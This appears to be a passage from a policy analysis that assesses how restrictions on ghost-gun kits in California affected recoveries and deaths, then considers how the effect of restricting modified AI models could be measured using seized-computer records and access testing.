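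A stronger study would compare monthly recoveries in states that had already banned unmarked kits with those in states that had not. The federal rule changed little in states with a ban, so a larger fall in the other states after August 2022 would be better evidence that the rule worked. Researchers could also compare guns made from kits with other home-made guns in the same city, because the same police force recovers both.

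### Deaths

A fall in recoveries matters mainly if it reduces harm. California's gun homicide rate fell by 35 percent between 2021 and 2024, which the California Office of Gun Violence Prevention attributes partly to the state's action on ghost guns. But the state also took guns from people under court orders and funded programmes for those most likely to shoot or be shot. The office thinks these programmes may have had the largest measurable effect of all the state's investments.

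NYU GPH's *Ghost Gun Recoveries Associated with Suicide Rates in California* (2026) describes a study that compared ghost gun recoveries in each California county from 2014 to 2023 with gun deaths there. An extra 20 recoveries per 100,000 people was associated with a 6.4 percent higher rate of gun suicide the following year. The researchers found no significant link with gun homicide or with gun deaths overall.

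The homicide result is a reason to doubt that ghost guns drove California's rise and fall in murders. It does not rule out an effect, because someone who can't get a ghost gun may use another gun. Recoveries are also a crude measure of how many ghost guns a county has, since they depend partly on how actively its police look for them.

Too few suicides seem to involve ghost guns to explain the suicide result. About 1,500 Californians a year die by gun suicide, so a 6.4 percent increase would mean roughly 100 more deaths a year. Yet ATF's records link only 203 ghost guns to suicides nationwide between 2017 and 2023. Police may seldom trace a gun after a suicide, so the true number is surely higher. But counties where ghost guns spread may also have differed in other ways that affected suicide, such as a general rise in gun ownership. The researchers call for stronger regulation, which may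 be justified on other grounds, but this association does not show how many lives regulation would save.

ATF's records show that ghost guns are used in serious crime. Between 2017 and 2023, police linked 1,692 of them to homicides or attempted homicides and 4,106 to other violent offences. Police recorded most of the 92,702 ghost guns in the count under possession, other weapon offences or a general investigation. *Ghost guns and crime* (De Biasi, Braga and colleagues, 2024) compared recoveries in two California cities because so little was known about which types of ghost gun police were finding and in what crimes. A count of recoveries gives a gun from a murder the same weight as a gun from a traffic stop, so it is a poor measure of how much violence a law prevented.

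### Printed guns and conversion devices

Printed guns spread while kits were becoming harder to buy. In 20 cities with five years of data, police recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to NPR's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes*. That is an increase of 916 percent, though NPR and Everytown, the gun-control group that collected the data, describe it as about 1,000 percent.

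In The Daily Record's *Gun safety advocates warn of surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons in US* (2025), Nick Suplina of Everytown said the number was "doubling or tripling year over year" and compared it with the early spread of kit guns. The number grew by about 79 percent a year on average, which is less than doubling. His comparison holds up well, because ATF's national count of ghost guns grew at a similar rate, about 85 percent a year, between 2017 and 2021.

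Some of the growth in printed guns probably comes from people who would have bought a kit but now print a frame instead. NPR reports that printed guns are concentrated in places with stronger gun laws, where kits are hardest to buy. In New York City, recoveries of printed guns rose from 33 in 2023 to 123 in 2024. That increase could account for much of the city's rebound in ghost guns that year. Police there told Kriegstein in 2026 that they were still finding more printed guns, even though total ghost guns remained below the 2024 level.

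California officials report that sellers are also adapting, moving from unfinished frames to products and services for people who make guns with 3D printers and milling machines.

Printed guns have so far made up for only a small part of the decline in kit guns. Across 20 cities, annual recoveries of printed guns rose by 293 in four years. In the ten cities above, recoveries of all ghost guns fell by 522 in a single year. This comparison is rough because the cities and years differ. Better printers and metal parts could lead printed guns to replace more of the kit guns.

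Former ATF officials disagree about how serious a threat printed guns are. Carlos Canino, who ran ATF's Los Angeles office, told the Washington Examiner that printed guns "are not a thing" and that most recovered ghost guns come from kits. He was talking about guns made entirely of printed parts. Police figures may also include guns with a printed frame and a metal barrel, which work much better. Marianos was more worried, because printed parts are improving.

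Conversion devices also became far more common, although ATF's figure of only 148 for 2020 suggests that police were recording them inconsistently. According to Everytown, 28 cities reported recovering over 1,100 devices for Glock pistols in 2024.

Enforcement against kits probably did not cause this growth in conversion devices. A conversion device makes an existing gun more dangerous, so someone who has no gun can't use one in place of a kit. If people had turned to these devices because they couldn't buy kits, California should also have had many more of them. It accounted for 45 percent of the ghost guns traced nationally between 2017 and 2023 but under 3 percent of the conversion devices traced from 2019 to 2023, while Florida accounted for almost 18 percent of the devices.

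### Kits already sold

The rule on kits applies to new sales, so it does not affect guns that people finished before 2022. One company sold Californians more than 200,000 kits between 2017 and 2023. Over the same years, ATF traced 41,998 ghost guns in the state, while the state's own count was 37,390. The two agencies collect their reports separately, and ATF's figure includes conversion devices.

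Even if every ghost gun police had recovered by the end of 2023 came from that company, they had recovered about one in five of its kits. They recovered roughly another 14,000 ghost guns in 2024 and 2025, which on the same assumption leaves about 144,000 of the 200,000 kits. If police kept recovering 7,000 a year and nobody made any new ones, it would take about 20 years to collect the rest.

This is an upper estimate for that company's kits. Many buyers never finished theirs, some took them to other states, and others own a finished gun that will never be involved in a crime. If buyers finished only half of the kits, there would be about 44,000 guns, or six years' worth of recoveries. Other companies sold kits too, so the total could be higher in either case.

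Marianos likewise says that bans in general can disrupt supply but do little about guns criminals already have. He would put more effort into prosecuting people who carry guns illegally. David Pucino of Giffords Law Center told The Trace in 2024 to expect a "continuous, slow decline", and California's figures have followed that pattern so far.

Recoveries still fell faster than the number of these guns in private hands can have fallen. This suggests that police had been recovering many kit guns soon after they were sold, because some buyers wanted them for crime or for resale to criminals. Stopping new sales cuts off those buyers immediately, while hobbyists' guns reach criminals slowly, through theft or private sale. A law can therefore bring an early benefit even if it leaves most existing guns alone.

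Old model weights also remain in circulation, but seizing copies does not use up the supply. An old model loses value when better ones are released, while a pistol from 2021 does not become outdated in that way.

### Why kits were an easy target

Polymer80 accounted for more than 88 percent of the ghost guns whose maker ATF could identify, but many ghost guns carry no sign of who made their parts. Even so, few illegal markets depend so heavily on one lawful company.

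If a seller with 88 percent of a market closes and half of its customers find another source, total supply falls by 44 percent. In a market of 20 equal sellers, closing one would reduce supply by only 2.5 percent at the same rate of switching, and officials would have to win many more cases to get the same result.

Polymer80 was also hard to replace. A rival needed moulds, stock, advertising and a way to take payments, all of which would make it visible to the same regulators and lawyers. It would also have had to start selling after the 2022 rule had made the business riskier. A rival could follow the rule by putting serial numbers on its kits and running background checks, but it would then lose the customers who had wanted to avoid those requirements.

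Everytown Research's *Polymer 80 Ghost Guns Recovered by Law Enforcement in 43 US Cities* (2025) uses data from 43 police departments and reports that recoveries of Polymer80 guns fell by 43 percent between 2022 and 2024. Everytown's lawyers worked on some of the suits against the company, so the group has an interest in showing that the suits succeeded. But the fall is in line with California's, and the company was still trading for most of the period. The federal rule and the earlier settlements must therefore have reduced its sales, or at least the sales that led to crime, before it closed.

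Printed guns have no supplier like this. Many people design the files, and sites around the world store them. The printers come from companies whose customers mostly have no interest in guns. Mark Kraft, a retired ATF agent, told The Trace that the 2022 rule had clearly affected a couple of types of ghost gun but not all of them. The record on kits is good evidence that closing a concentrated trade works, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the supply is scattered.

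### What a similar test for AI would need

Researchers can argue about California's figures because police have to report the guns they recover, the state counts ghost guns separately, and the records began years before the law changed. There appears to be no equivalent of trace data for AI models, so a government that restricted modified models would have no reliable count of their use in crime to measure the result.

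A gun often stays at the scene or on the suspect, while a model leaves only its output. A fraudulent email may show no sign that AI wrote it, let alone which model did. Public databases of AI incidents rely largely on press reports, so a rise in recorded incidents may only reflect growing interest among journalists.

Download counts can't substitute for a measure of use in crime, because they measure supply. They are closer to Polymer80's sales figures than to ATF's gun traces. A ban could halve downloads from the main host without changing use in crime, if the people who stopped were hobbyists or if criminals moved to another site.

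The nearest thing to a recovered gun is a model on a seized computer. Police who already search a suspect's laptop could record five facts about any AI model they find:

- the base model it came from, which a descent test could help to establish
- whether somebody had removed its safeguards
- where and when the suspect obtained it, if the files or browser history show this
- what the suspect used it for
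- whether the suspect also used a closed model for the same purpose

The last item would provide a comparison like California's guns with serial numbers. Suppose police examined 1,000 seized computers a year in fraud cases and found that modified models had been used on 100 of them before a new rule and on 60 afterwards. The rule probably had some effect if the number of suspects who used closed models for fraud stayed at about 200, but if that number rose to 240, the suspects may have switched to closed models. Developers of closed models could supply further evidence, because they can see and report misuse of their own services.

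When the suspect obtained the model matters as much as the number of cases. ATF can calculate how long ago a gun was sold, which helps separate new supply from old stock. With the same information about models, researchers could see whether a rule had stopped people from getting new models or whether they were still using copies they got before it took effect.

Comparisons between places would be harder for AI models than for guns. California and Georgia have different gun laws and separate police records, but people in both states can download the same model on the same day. Researchers would have to compare base models instead. Hosts might, for example, remove modified versions of one model but not those of a similar one. If criminal use of the first model then fell, and criminal use of the second did not rise by the same amount, that would suggest that removal worked.

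Such figures would share many of the gun data's faults. Police would find more models by learning to look for them, much as they found more ghost guns after ATF's training. Careful criminals would encrypt their files, or run the model on a rented server so that nothing is left on their laptops. Suspects whose computers police seize are not typical of everyone who misuses AI, just as traced guns are not a random sample of crime guns.

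Abuse images are the easiest place to start because part of a reporting system already exists. American online companies must report any child sexual abuse material they find to a national clearing house. An image seldom shows which model made it, but investigators who seize the computer can often find out. Standard records of those cases, begun before any new restriction took effect, would let researchers compare cases from before and after it.

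For other crimes, regulators could measure how hard it is to get a modified model. Every few months, testers could record how long an ordinary user needs to find one that runs on a home computer and answers a fixed set of dangerous requests. That would show whether a rule had made access harder, though not whether it had prevented any crime.
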